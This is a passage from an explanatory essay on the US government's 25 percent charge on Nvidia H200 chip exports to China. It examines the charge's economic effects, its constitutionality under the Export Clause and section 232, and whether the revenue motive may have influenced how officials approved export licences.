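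Very few of those chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the licence records from December 2025 to May 2026 are labelled "Approved, not shipped". The Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received chips in August, but Beijing required most of the licensed chips to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Huang told the investigators that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year, but Nvidia's licensed sales there were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October.

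When the buyer's government fixes the quantity, a tax mostly transfers money. Suppose Beijing lets in only 100,000 chips in the running example. Buyers would pay up to $29,000 above the production cost of each chip, and Nvidia would still want to sell all 100,000 under any American tax of up to $28,000. A 25 percent share of the $34,000 price would raise $850 million without changing the number of chips China received.

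Who pays the tax depends on the price before the tax. If Nvidia already charges as much as buyers will pay, the tax comes out of its profit, and the United States as a whole gains nothing. If Nvidia instead charges its usual price of $15,000 above cost, the companies with import permits get each chip for $14,000 less than it is worth to them. An American tax could collect some of that difference, which would be a gain for the exporting side. Beijing could try to keep the money in China by charging for the permits itself.

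A full 25 percent share of the $2.4 billion of licensed sales would be $600 million. That revenue can't be evidence that the charge restrained exports, because Beijing limited imports to well below the number of chips Washington had licensed. For the same reason, the low deliveries don't show that the American cap was tight enough. If Beijing had let its companies import freely, they could have bought hundreds of thousands more H200s under the existing licences.

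### Whether Washington may charge for exports

Under the Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exports that was set at 0.125 percent of the cargo's value. The government had called it a fee for using the ports, but the Court found that a charge based on value didn't match the services an exporter used. A charge of a quarter of a chip's price looks even less like payment for a service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which the Bureau issues licences, also forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

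Collecting the money as an import tariff answers both objections, at least formally. The Constitution allows import duties, and section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The proclamation relies on that section, stating that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs and that this dependence on imports is dangerous.

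The duty exempts nearly all the chips Americans use, which weakens this answer. A tariff that falls mainly on chips passing through the country can do little to reduce American dependence on foreign factories. Because the design fits the stated purpose poorly, a court might conclude that the tariff is really a tax on exports. The government could reply that the duty is owed when a chip enters the country, whether or not it later leaves, and that Congress gave the president wide discretion over threats from imports.

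A legal challenge would also need a willing plaintiff. Nvidia pays the duty, but it might lose its licences if it won in court. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called access to the Chinese market "a big gift". BigGo Finance reports that he considered the demand for a share of revenue unusual but said Nvidia would comply if the government followed proper procedures and applied the rule to the whole industry.

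These legal limits make some of the combinations described earlier hard to use in the United States. A cap with free licences raises no tax question, but auctioning the licences probably does, because the winning bids would depend on the exports' value. The Supreme Court has allowed ordinary income tax on exporters' profits since 1918. Such a tax would not reduce exports, because the number of chips that gives exporters the most profit before tax also gives them the most after it.

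### Whether the money distorts security decisions

Critics of the charge worry more about how it might affect officials' judgement than about its form. When it negotiated its earlier 15 percent share of H20 sales, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said the government shouldn't gamble with national security to raise revenue. After the release of Huang's testimony, Representative Gregory Meeks said the testimony showed how far the administration had put national security "up for sale".

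The effect of a revenue motive on exports depends on whether officials can change the tax rate. If the rate is fixed at 25 percent, each additional $30,000 chip they approve brings in up to $7,500, however much harm it does. If they can also change the rate, a government seeking as much revenue as possible would raise its share to about two-thirds in the running example. Exports would then fall from 1.42 million to about 980,000, which is better but still almost twice the best number. A revenue motive is most dangerous when the best number is zero, because a ban brings in nothing.

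The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Revenue is only one possible reason for the pressure, since the administration also wanted concessions from Beijing in trade talks and Nvidia lobbied for access to the Chinese market. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a different justification in January, when Kessler said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

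Other facts suggest that money was not decisive. Officials approved only about a quarter of the chips companies had asked to export. At H200 prices, the other 2.5 million would have raised up to $19 billion, although many of those requests may have been inflated or still awaiting a decision. In November 2026 the same department tightened controls on rented chips, which was likely to reduce American companies' sales. At the October quarter's pace, the treasury might collect $2.4 billion a year, which is less than a tenth of 1 percent of federal revenue.

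Customs duties go to the Treasury, so the budget of the Commerce officials who review licences doesn't depend on approving exports. That safeguard doesn't apply to the president, who by Huang's account negotiated the rate personally. A stronger safeguard would be to decide which buyers may have chips, and how many, before discussing a charge. Congress could also require the Bureau to publish its estimate of the harm and its reasons for the cap. Lawmakers could then check whether approvals rose when the government needed money.
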